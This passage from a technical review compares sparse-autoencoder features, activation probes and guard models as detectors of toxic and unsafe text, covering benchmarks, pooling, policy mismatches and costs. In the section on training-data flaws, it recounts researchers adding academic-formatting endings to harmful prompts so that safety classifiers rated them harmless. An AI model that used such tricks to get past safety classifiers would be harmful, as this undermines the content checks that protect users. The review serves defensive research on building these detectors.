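- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted on the 16 or 128 features whose average value differed most between the two classes.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to the five simple methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on separate test texts, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose the best simple method has a validation AUC of 0.91 and the SAE probe has 0.92. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe, and comparing the two methods' AUCs on the test texts would show whether this was a real improvement or luck.

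With about a thousand training examples per task, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. The procedure slightly disadvantages SAEs, because it includes several SAE probes and each one is another chance to select a probe that scored well by luck. The researchers acknowledge this, but SAE probes also did worse in their direct comparison of the best probe of each type.

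They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured features, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes were selected on as many as 40 datasets in some conditions, but gave no meaningful gain on average in any of them. The main results also held for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

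Moderation teams often have few toxic examples and many harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found a way to handle this imbalance that does not require an SAE. They trained linear, attention and SAE-based probes to detect spam emails, using 1 to 10 spam examples. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of only as many as there were spam examples, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, their recall rose by about 9 percentage points. Spam is an easy concept for current models, as the researchers note, so the gain could differ for veiled abuse.

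### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage for the features that Kantamneni and colleagues did not. This may be partly because Gallifant and colleagues gave the features information from every token but gave the probe only the last token. A last-token probe can miss an insult in the middle of a long comment, while the summed features include it.

Bricken and colleagues made the comparison more even by also taking the maximum of each raw activation across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this is a poor way to pool raw activations. If a message has two tokens with the activations (3, −4) and (−2, 5), taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 5), which matches neither token. If a low value in the second entry signalled an insult, the maximum would remove it. An SAE feature does not have this problem, because it is never negative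 and a high value means that its pattern appeared somewhere in the text. Still, maximum pooling did improve the raw-activation classifier on Anthropic's synthetic prompts.

A better way to use the whole text is an attention probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for. It has two lists of weights, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and its score for a text with activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ at each token $t$ is

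$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ works like an ordinary probe at each token, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gets. For example, suppose a text has three tokens, with $\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}$ equal to 0, 3 and 0, and $\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}$ equal to −1, 4 and −1. The middle token gets about 91% of the attention, and the score is about 3.5. A last-token probe with the same $\mathbf{v}$ would give this text a score of −1.

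Kantamneni and colleagues added attention probes to test how much of the SAE's advantage came from comparing it with a weak baseline. Against a last-token probe, last-token SAE features won on 2.2% of datasets and maximum-pooled SAE features on 19.6%. When both the SAE features and the baseline probes could use either last-token or pooled methods, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The paper describes this as a test on 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those. These counts are small, but they suggest that more than half of the apparent benefit of pooled features came from comparing them with a probe that reads only one token.

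One of these datasets covers hate speech in tweets, which is much closer to a moderator's work than most of the others. The AUC values below use an SAE with about 400 features active per token.

| Detector | Tokens used | AUC on hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last | 0.722 |
| SAE features | Last | 0.674 |
| SAE features | Maximum over all | 0.788 |
| Attention probe | All, weighted | 0.812 |

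The fourth row suggests that the SAE does not help, although a gap of 0.024 on one task could be chance. Comparing only the first and third rows would lead to the opposite conclusion. A more reliable finding is that using the whole text made a large difference to both methods, so a platform that tests a linear probe on the last token alone will probably underestimate probes.

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed this disagreement in October 2026. They argue that pooling alone cannot explain it, since both groups tested pooled features. Isolating the cause, they say, would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier. Their survey proposes such an experiment but does not report one. For a known target such as toxicity, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe that gets the same number of labels as the SAE method.

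### Feature selection and the choice of score

The groups also used different numbers of features. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 in their main tests, even though accuracy on almost all tasks rose as they added more. Gallifant and colleagues used every feature in the SAE, at least 16,000. In their toxicity results, small selected sets scored about 0.10 lower in F1 than the full set, so the 128-feature cap could explain part of the disagreement.

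The version of the detector with the strongest case for higher accuracy also loses most of its transparency. Gallifant and colleagues fitted their classifier with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. A flag can therefore be the sum of many small contributions, which a moderator cannot read much more easily than a linear probe.

How the small set of features is chosen also matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that ranking features by the difference in their average values favours features that take large values. Suppose one feature averages 50 on toxic texts and 45 on harmless ones, while another averages 2 on toxic texts and is always zero on harmless ones. The first has the larger difference, 5 against 2, but the second is probably a much better detector. Earlier tests suggest that correcting for scale helps when the set has fewer than 32 features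 and matters little for larger sets. Ranking without this correction may have hurt the performance of the 16-feature probes in the test on 113 tasks, but it is less likely to explain the results with 128 features.

Gallifant and colleagues also used binarisation. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell. Their test was a useful check but not a replication, because they binarised after taking the maximum, whereas Gallifant and colleagues binarised after summing and then kept all the features.

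Results also depend on whether researchers report a method's best score or its average. Gallifant and colleagues prefer the full set of features because of its peak performance, but they report that its scores varied more than those of the raw activations, largely because of poor transfer from German to Chinese. Small sets of features chosen by mean difference had a higher average F1 than the full set, and their scores varied less.

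Comparing best scores tends to favour the method with more variants. If twelve equally good detectors each have a measured F1 that is off by about 0.02 through chance, the best of them will look about 0.03 better than it is. Gallifant and colleagues tried SAEs of two sizes for each model, with several ways of pooling and with or without binarisation, so they had many more feature-based variants than probes. They also used the best hidden-state result for each task as their baseline, which limits the bias but does not remove it. In the test on 113 tasks, detectors were chosen on validation texts, which is closer to what a platform can do in practice.

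The studies also used different measures. Gallifant and colleagues report F1, while Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC. A probe can rank texts as well as a feature-based detector but have a lower F1 because its threshold is poorly chosen. Differences of a few hundredths between studies that use different measures may therefore mean very little.

### Texts unlike the training examples

Abuse changes faster than training data, so a detector's performance on unfamiliar texts can matter more than its performance on a matched test set. In theory, features should also have their greatest advantage on unfamiliar texts, and the strongest result for them comes from such a test. Bricken and colleagues translated or encoded the prompts in one of their synthetic test sets, for example into Korean, Hebrew or base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these altered prompts,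 the feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labelled the question differently depending on whether the student wrote it in full words or in text-message shorthand. The feature-based classifier labelled both versions harmless.

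Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite on eight tasks with altered test texts, where ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes. Three of the tasks changed the language, while others altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The researchers traced one failure, in detecting whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", to a single feature. It had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and did not fire on the French phrase at all. The researchers also had a language model rank the features by relevance, and removed those that looked irrelevant. This helped on two of the three tasks they tried, but recovered only a small part of the loss.

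Both results may be right. Detecting the phrase "living room" depends on wording, and a feature tied to English spelling works well until the language changes. Dangerous biology is a more abstract topic, and Bricken and colleagues added extra biology text when they trained their SAE. Toxicity falls between the two, so a platform cannot assume the 0.96 result will carry over.

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar texts comes from negative results that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Like the bioweapons prompts, these were requests to a chatbot, not abusive posts. The training data combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions.

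To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The test on unfamiliar data used prompts from other collections, including some that sound toxic but are not, and jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the unfamiliar set had 3,850.

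A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

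Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations isolates the effect of the information that the SAE loses. This change lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A platform that tests only on texts like its training data would therefore not notice the larger loss.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may fail to learn the relevant concepts cleanly, or miss some of them altogether. It may also learn features for misleading patterns, in which case using only a small set of features would not guard against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the possibility that SAEs miss concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built artificial data with known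 features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The true features of real activations are unknown, so this figure does not carry over directly.

After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool. The team's task may have been unusually favorable to probes. In a chat model, a marker closes the user's turn, and the researchers think information about harmful content naturally collects there. A probe at that position did almost as well as one that took the maximum over the prompt. Forum comments given to a base model have no such marker, and the low AUC of the last-token probe on hate-speech tweets suggests that the advantage may disappear without it.

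### Finding flaws in the training data

SAE features have a better record for inspecting datasets. The features that have the most weight in a classifier, or that differ most between classes, can show what the classifier has learned from the labels, including things it should not have learned.

Bricken and colleagues noticed a feature with a large negative weight, which the classifier treated as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or headings in italics, which have nothing to do with whether a prompt about pathogens is dangerous. In three of their synthetic sets, it was active on 10 to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless, so the classifier had learned an incidental pattern in how the synthetic prompts were written.

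Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy on most of the synthetic sets but left it about the same on the prompts written by people. The test sets probably shared the flaw, so the classifier scored higher by relying on it, and ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then used the flaw to attack the classifiers. They took 300 harmful prompts and added three different endings to each, such as a request for an abstract of up to 150 words with keywords in italics. The ratings of almost all 900 altered prompts changed from strongly harmful to strongly harmless. The attack worked on both the feature-based classifier and the raw-activation classifier, since both had learned from the same data. The researchers also looked for weaknesses by studying the raw activations with the largest weights, which led them to try polite endings such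 as thanking the assistant in advance. These endings changed few ratings.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless collection included questions. The researchers standardised the formatting before running their comparison. A moderation dataset could easily have the same fault, for instance if the toxic comments came from a forum where people rarely use capital letters and the harmless ones from a news site.

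Simpler methods can also find such flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, in which one of the best SAE features responded to punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran a logistic regression classifier, trained on the same data, over about 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. The SAE is more convenient because public catalogues already describe many features, and it separates several patterns that a classifier merges into one score.

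The same study found that a single feature can expose wrong labels, which is relevant to toxicity because toxicity labels are often disputed. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the feature often fired on clearly ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". A logistic regression also exposed such errors. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression.

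A plausible reason is that the logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. A feature that responds to insults might similarly help check annotators' labels. This would not fix bad labels in general, though, since SAE probes gave no benefit on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used SAE features to clean the data on which the linear probe then did so well, which complicates the comparison. They think the probe would otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns. They add that the SAE does not have to belong to the model that runs the detector, because the flaws are in the texts. A platform could check its labelled comments with a small public model and its SAEs, correct the flaws it finds, and train a linear probe on a different model.

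## Benchmark comparisons with separate moderation models

Most platforms will compare a linear probe or an SAE with existing moderation tools rather than with each other. These tools include services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint and guard models such as Llama Guard, which are ready to use and need no access to activations. Several papers from 2026 report that internal detectors match or beat these systems. Almost all of these papers test on chatbot prompts and responses, where "unsafe" covers crime, self-harm and sex as well as abuse.

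### NExT-Guard

Most guard models judge a chatbot's response only once it is complete, when a user reading along has already seen it. Fang and colleagues designed NExT-Guard to judge the response at every token. Earlier token-by-token detectors were trained on texts in which annotators had marked each unsafe token, which is expensive. NExT-Guard needs only one label per text.

The detector reads the activations of a guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, and passes them through an SAE. To find the relevant features, the researchers run labelled safe and unsafe texts through both and take each feature's maximum over the tokens of a text. They then score each feature $j$ by its standardised mean difference:

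$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those maxima over the unsafe or the safe texts. For example, a feature that averages 6 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 2, scores (6 − 1)/(3 + 2) = 1. A feature with averages of 2 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 scores 0.6. The highest-scoring features, typically 32, form the set $S$.

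In use, the detector multiplies each selected feature's value at the current token, $a_{t,j}$, by its score and adds up the results:

$$c_t = \sum_{j \in S} s_j\, a_{t,j}$$

If the two features in the example have values of 4 and 5 at some token, the total is 1 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. With a threshold of 6, the detector would stop the response there. The scores are adjusted for differences in scale between features, but the values they multiply are not, so a feature whose values reach 50 can outweigh several that never pass 5, even if its score is no higher.

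Fang and colleagues checked when detectors stopped a response, using 300 responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe token. NExT-Guard tended to stop close to that token, while two streaming detectors trained on token labels often stopped earlier, before anything unsafe had appeared. This timing matters for a chatbot but much less for a forum post, which is complete when the moderator receives it.

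The main results are F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three sets of prompts and three sets of responses. The last column shows the best guard model among those that judge complete texts.

| Benchmark | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 88.9 | 75.0 | 87.9 (WildGuard) |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.0 | 81.3 | 86.3 (NemoGuard) |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 96.9 | 98.8 (Llama Guard 3) |
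| **Average, prompts** | 90.8 | 84.4 | 88.6 (WildGuard) |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 88.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 (Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen) |
| BeaverTails, responses | 81.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 (Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen) |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 82.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 (NemoGuard) |
| **Average, responses** | 84.3 | 77.7 | 78.0 (Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen) |

The lead over WildGuard on prompts is 2.2 points, about the same as the margin of error the researchers give for most single scores. One of the three benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 on it. Such a detector would also score fairly well on Aegis, whose test set has 233 harmful and 126 safe prompts according to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). Its F1 would be about 79, higher than the 75.0 of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

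NExT-Guard has a higher response average than the guard model whose activations it reads only because of SafeRLHF. It scores 3.6 points lower than that model on BeaverTails and 2.2 points lower on Aegis 2.0. Without SafeRLHF, its average would be 82.1, compared with 85.0 for the guard model.

The guard models' SafeRLHF scores in Fang and colleagues' table look normal. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) lists similar scores of 44.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 64.2 for WildGuard, compared with Fang and colleagues' 44.1 and 62.9. The best guard model in Sai, Wen and Chen's larger table, BeaverDam, reaches 72.1. NExT-Guard scores about 17 points above the best guard model in either paper on this benchmark, but below several guard models on the other two sets of responses.

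One possible reason is the calibration data. Fang and colleagues took their labelled texts from the training splits of public safety benchmarks, but do not name the datasets. If SafeRLHF's training split was among them, the researchers chose and weighted the features partly to reproduce SafeRLHF's labels, while most of the guard models had learned other policies. The test texts would still be new to the detector, but the comparison would be between systems fitted to different policies.

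Fang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a general model not fine-tuned as a guard, and F1 stayed between 80 and 85 on the response benchmarks when they used a middle or late layer. They argue that guard models already contain signals about each token's risk, which their detector extracts. But if a model without guard training does almost as well, much of the detector's performance must come from general knowledge of language and the calibration labels.

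It is also unclear which SAE produced the scores. In the abstract and introduction, Fang and colleagues say they use published SAEs for the underlying base model, which would make the method easy to copy, but in the description of the experiments they say they trained an SAE on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. A platform that had to train its own SAE would have much more work to do than "training-free" in the paper's title suggests.

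A variant marked with an asterisk uses layer 18 and, unlike the simpler version, trains a classifier. The three features that best match the text labels mark tokens as unsafe, but only in texts already labelled unsafe. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to predict those marks from 10,000 features. This variant averages 90.4 on prompts and 82.0 on responses, slightly below the simpler version. The simpler version was therefore at least as accurate on these benchmarks, and it is easier to interpret because a moderator could hardly follow a decision based on 10,000 features.

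### Probes against guard models

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations at the last token. The probe is a nonlinear neural network with six layers and is less than 0.2% of the size of the language model. The probe's F1 was 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0.

The first figure comes from the easier part of WildJailbreak. Khatri and colleagues kept only the plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts and left out the jailbreak-style ones, although the attacker they describe would use jailbreaks. They had no guard model scores for the subset they kept.

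The guard models' scores on the other two benchmarks, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, were copied from earlier papers. WildGuard scores 84.4 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on Aegis 2.0, so the probe looks competitive with a model hundreds of times its size. However, the probe was trained on each benchmark's own training texts. BeaverDam scores 89.9 on BeaverTails, 7 points above the probe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports 86.8 on Aegis 2.0 prompts for a guard model trained on that dataset. The probe may still be the better choice because it costs so little to run, but these figures do not show that it is as accurate as a guard model fitted to the same policy.

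Khatri and colleagues also conclude that safety information is linearly separable inside the model. Results from a six-layer network can't establish this, because such a network could learn a boundary of almost any shape.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by running every system on the same texts. Its detector uses a small network, not an SAE, to recognise 23 narrow concepts in the activations of Mistral 7B. The concepts include making a threat, spreading hate speech and discussing ethnic identity, and the researchers trained the network on example sentences they generated for each one. A person then writes rules that combine the concepts. The rule for racism, for example, fires if the model is creating content, ethnic identity is a topic, and either a threat or hate speech is present. A moderator can see which concepts triggered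 a flag, and the researchers named those concepts in advance.

The test covered nine kinds of misuse, including racist and anti-LGBTQ content but also scams, phishing and election propaganda. For each kind, it used 100 harmful conversations and 500 closely related harmless ones, all written by GPT-4.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that are not flagged, so a detector that flags nothing gets 0.50.

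| System | Average balanced accuracy | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Classifier trained on activations for each category | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Perspective | 0.55 | 0.02 |

OpenAI's endpoint scored 1.00 on anti-LGBTQ content and 0.99 on racism, despite its low averages. It did poorly on delusional conversations, elections and all three kinds of scam, where it scored exactly 0.50. It was not designed to detect most of these. The results in the table give no reason to replace it on a platform that only needs to detect hate.

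Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote the rules for the nine categories they tested, and the same model generated both the training sentences and the test conversations. On ordinary conversations from two outside collections, GAVEL's false positive rate was 8.8% on one and 0.8% on the other, compared with an average of zero in the main test. When they asked GPT-4 to judge the conversations and told it what to look for in each category, it matched GAVEL on plainly worded violations.

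### Guard models with hidden reasoning

Guard models have meanwhile improved. Those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict tend to be more accurate but much slower, so several groups now train guards to reason without producing text. Sai and colleagues trained a Llama model to write a step-by-step analysis, then replaced the written steps one at a time with hidden steps, in which the model takes its own internal state as its next input. The finished model, CoLaGuard, runs six hidden steps and then outputs only the labels.

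The 8-billion-parameter CoLaGuard averaged an F1 of 83.8 across ten sets of prompts and responses. A version that writes out its reasoning had the same average, and Llama Guard 3 scored 8 points lower. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,408 for the version that writes out its reasoning and 111 for Llama Guard 3.

On ToxicChat's real chatbot prompts, CoLaGuard scores 75.3. Islam and colleagues list 81.2 for another such model, LatentGuard, 61.4 for OpenAI's endpoint and 83.7 for their own LR-Guard. LR-Guard processes 32 learned tokens for hidden reasoning in one pass. Some are for the best harmless reading of a prompt, some for the best harmful reading and some for weighing the two.

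A small text model trained on ToxicChat without any reasoning scores 82.2, so the hidden reasoning may add very little on this benchmark. None of the internal detectors described above has a published F1 score on ToxicChat.

LR-Guard can also produce a written explanation on request, and *RealGuard* (2026) describes a similar design. In LR-Guard, a separate component writes the explanation after the verdict and is trained to imitate the written reasoning of an older model. The explanation doesn't affect the verdict, so, like the written reasons of other guard models, it may not match what led to the flag. An SAE feature is at least part of the calculation behind the verdict, even if its label is wrong.

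### Each benchmark has its own policy

Islam and colleagues trained a separate version of LR-Guard on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The architecture and language model stayed the same, so the F1 scores show how much a detector's performance depends on whose labels it was trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
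|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

In every column, the version trained on the same dataset scores 6 to 15 points higher than the others. Part of this advantage comes from training on texts in the same style, and part from training on labels that follow the same policy. Most gaps between internal detectors and guard models are smaller than this advantage. The 25-point gap on SafeRLHF is larger, so the policy alone may not explain it.

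The policies differ in basic ways. BeaverTails labels a question and answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe, while many other datasets would label the question itself as unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes this difference and adds that BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safety label only 81.68% of the time. A three-point gap between two detectors is small compared with that much disagreement.

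Researchers also convert the same dataset into yes-or-no labels in different ways. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* counts a ToxicChat prompt as harmful if annotators marked it as toxic or as a jailbreak. A test that uses only the toxicity label would count a politely worded jailbreak as harmless, and a detector that flags it would lose precision. The paper also counts as harmful the borderline cases that Aegis annotators labeled "needs caution".

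According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the inconsistency between benchmarks is worse for prompts than for responses. Qwen3Guard handles it with a strict mode that treats controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) attributes unreliable evaluations to inconsistent annotation criteria in ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. Its system instead lets the operator set the categories and the threshold.

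Published scores for the same model can also differ. Fang and colleagues report an F1 of 70.3 for Llama Guard 3 on the Aegis prompts, while Sai and colleagues report 99.5. Both papers cite the same dataset, and Sai and colleagues report 74.1 and 71.8 on it for the two earlier Llama Guard models, so the 99.5 is probably an error or comes from a different test. Copying baselines from earlier papers, as Khatri and colleagues did, risks repeating such figures.

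### Thresholds and F1

Comparisons also depend on who sets each system's threshold and which texts they use to set it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 moderation systems by their fixed yes-or-no outputs. Many customers use the systems this way, but a system with a poor default threshold can score worse than one that is no better at ranking texts by harmfulness. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* tunes thresholds on separate development texts where a benchmark provides them and otherwise uses one fixed threshold. An internal detector has no default threshold, so researchers nearly always choose one for the comparison.

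F1 can rise even when a detector gets worse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that take written instructions but return only a choice or a probability. One of the datasets was HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that they reduced to 14,123 offensive and normal ones. When they gave one of the models, Laya, five similar labelled posts as a guide, its F1 rose from 57.3 to 59.3, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3% and its AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely better than guessing.

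When given the examples, Laya flagged many more posts, catching more offensive ones but also wrongly flagging more normal ones. F1 does not count the normal posts that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. It also does not measure how much abuse a detector catches at the very low false positive rate that a large platform needs.

Ordinary posts were hard to classify in the same experiments. On 14,046 tweets, Detoxify, a family of open toxicity classifiers, reached an F1 of at most 65.7, and Jev, the stronger of the two instructed models, reached 66.1. On HateXplain, the best Detoxify score was 57.0. By comparison, guard models and probes score above 80 on chatbot benchmarks, and *Qwen-Scope*'s detector reached an F1 above 0.90 on its half-toxic set of English comments.

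### Posts from real communities

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) reports one of the more realistic tests of moderation systems. It covers online communities for otome games, which are romance games played mainly by women, and some general gaming communities. Two annotators, each with more than six years' experience of otome games, labelled 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity but did not count angry criticism of a game unless it included an insult, slur, threat or harassment. The prompts for the language models contained instructions and five examples.

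| System | F1 on Weibo | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 45 | 30 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 18 | 9 |
| COLD, a classifier for Chinese | 33 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 82 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 75 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompted | 15 | 8 |

OpenAI's endpoint caught 12% of the toxic posts on Weibo and 6% on Reddit. Perspective did better, but the researchers had picked its thresholds, 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit, to give the highest F1 on these same posts, so it would probably have scored lower in normal use. They seem to have chosen the prompt for the language models in the same way, so the scores at the top of the table are somewhat inflated too.

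Much of the abuse on Weibo relies on slang, abbreviations and substituted characters, which a general classifier may never have seen. Many of the toxic posts on Reddit attack fictional characters. The annotators labeled these toxic, but a service built to protect people might reasonably not. Toxic posts made up only about 4.5% of the Reddit sample, or roughly 90 posts, so a handful of decisions can shift these scores by several points.

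Even so, a prompted language model is not always a safe choice, because GPT-4o did much worse than its smaller version. On Reddit it caught only 10% of toxic posts, although 90% of the posts it flagged were toxic. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, found similar differences when they tested a prompt on 491 web pages. The prompt had an F1 of 83 with GPT-4o, 64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 6 with a DeepSeek R1 model, against 63 for Perspective. The Microsoft team had refined the wording on GPT-4o, and it did not work as well with the other models.

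These results raise the standard for an internal detector. Beating Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint on community posts would be fairly easy. It would be impressive for an internal detector to beat a well-chosen language model given five examples from the community, but none of the studies covered so far has tested this. Each study includes only some of the methods a platform would want to compare.

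| Study | Texts | SAE features | Probe or other classifier on activations | Separate moderation systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Chatbot prompts and responses | Yes | No | Guard models |
| Khatri and colleagues | Chatbot prompts and responses | No | Yes | Scores copied from other papers |
| Rozenfeld and colleagues | Synthetic chatbot conversations | No | Yes | Llama Guard 4, Perspective, OpenAI |
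| *Qwen-Scope* | Multilingual online comments | Yes | No | None |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Multilingual online comments, chatbot prompts | Yes | Yes | None |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 tasks, including tweets | Yes | Yes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weibo and Reddit posts | No | No | Perspective, OpenAI, COLD, prompted models |

No study in the table tests SAE features, a probe and a guard model on the same social media posts. Such an experiment would not be expensive, because the labelled posts from the otome study are public, as are SAEs for several open models that handle both Chinese and English.

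### Cost and access

The strongest practical argument for internal detectors is that they add little computation if the platform already runs the language model on the text. A chatbot company does this for every prompt, so the activations are already available. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token to Mistral 7B's 31.8, an increase of less than 1%. Khatri and colleagues' probe took under a millisecond, while a separate guard model needs its own pass over the text, often on its own hardware. One pass of the language model can also serve many detectors, so each additional policy adds little computation.

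An SAE takes more compute than a probe, though still not much. With about 4,000 activations and 64,000 features, the encoder needs roughly 260 million multiplications per token, about 3% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs. If each feature has its own threshold, as in JumpReLU, a finished detector can compute only its 32 chosen features. A TopK SAE has to compute all 64,000 to find the strongest.

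A forum or game that moderates messages between people usually has no language model running on them, so it would have to run one just to get the activations. It could skip the layers above the one the detector uses, which might halve the computation, but the rest would still be in the same range as running a guard model of similar size. NExT-Guard also needs a separate model, even when it moderates a chatbot, because it uses the activations of Qwen3Guard rather than the chatbot's own. It offers earlier stopping and named features, but saves little computation.

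Separate models are also getting cheaper to run. The Ukrainian news article *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Musubi has released a small open model that applies a written policy to a message in under 50 milliseconds. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, another open policy model, fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. For a platform that has to pay for a model either way, a model that answers directly and accepts a new policy as text is simpler to operate than a language model with an SAE and a selected list of features.

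Access is the other constraint, because only someone who runs the model can read its activations. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and at most some probabilities. Moderation services return only scores and labels, or severity levels in the case of Microsoft's Azure service, described in *ExpGuard* (2026). Khatri and colleagues concede that an external guard is the best option for anyone without access to the model's internals. Only the provider of a closed model can add an internal detector to it, and a business that builds its chatbot on that model would see only what the provider chose to show.

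*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) notes that open-weight models can run locally, which suits uses with privacy concerns. Earlier work it cites found that open models small enough for consumer hardware were either inadequate for detecting harmful content or needed fine-tuning. A detector that uses the model's internal features could help, since fitting one takes a few hundred labelled texts and leaves the model unchanged.

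OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy, have open weights under a permissive licence. A platform that already runs one could record its activations and compare a probe, a set of features and the model's own classifications on the same posts, with almost no extra computation.

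## False alarms when toxic content is rare

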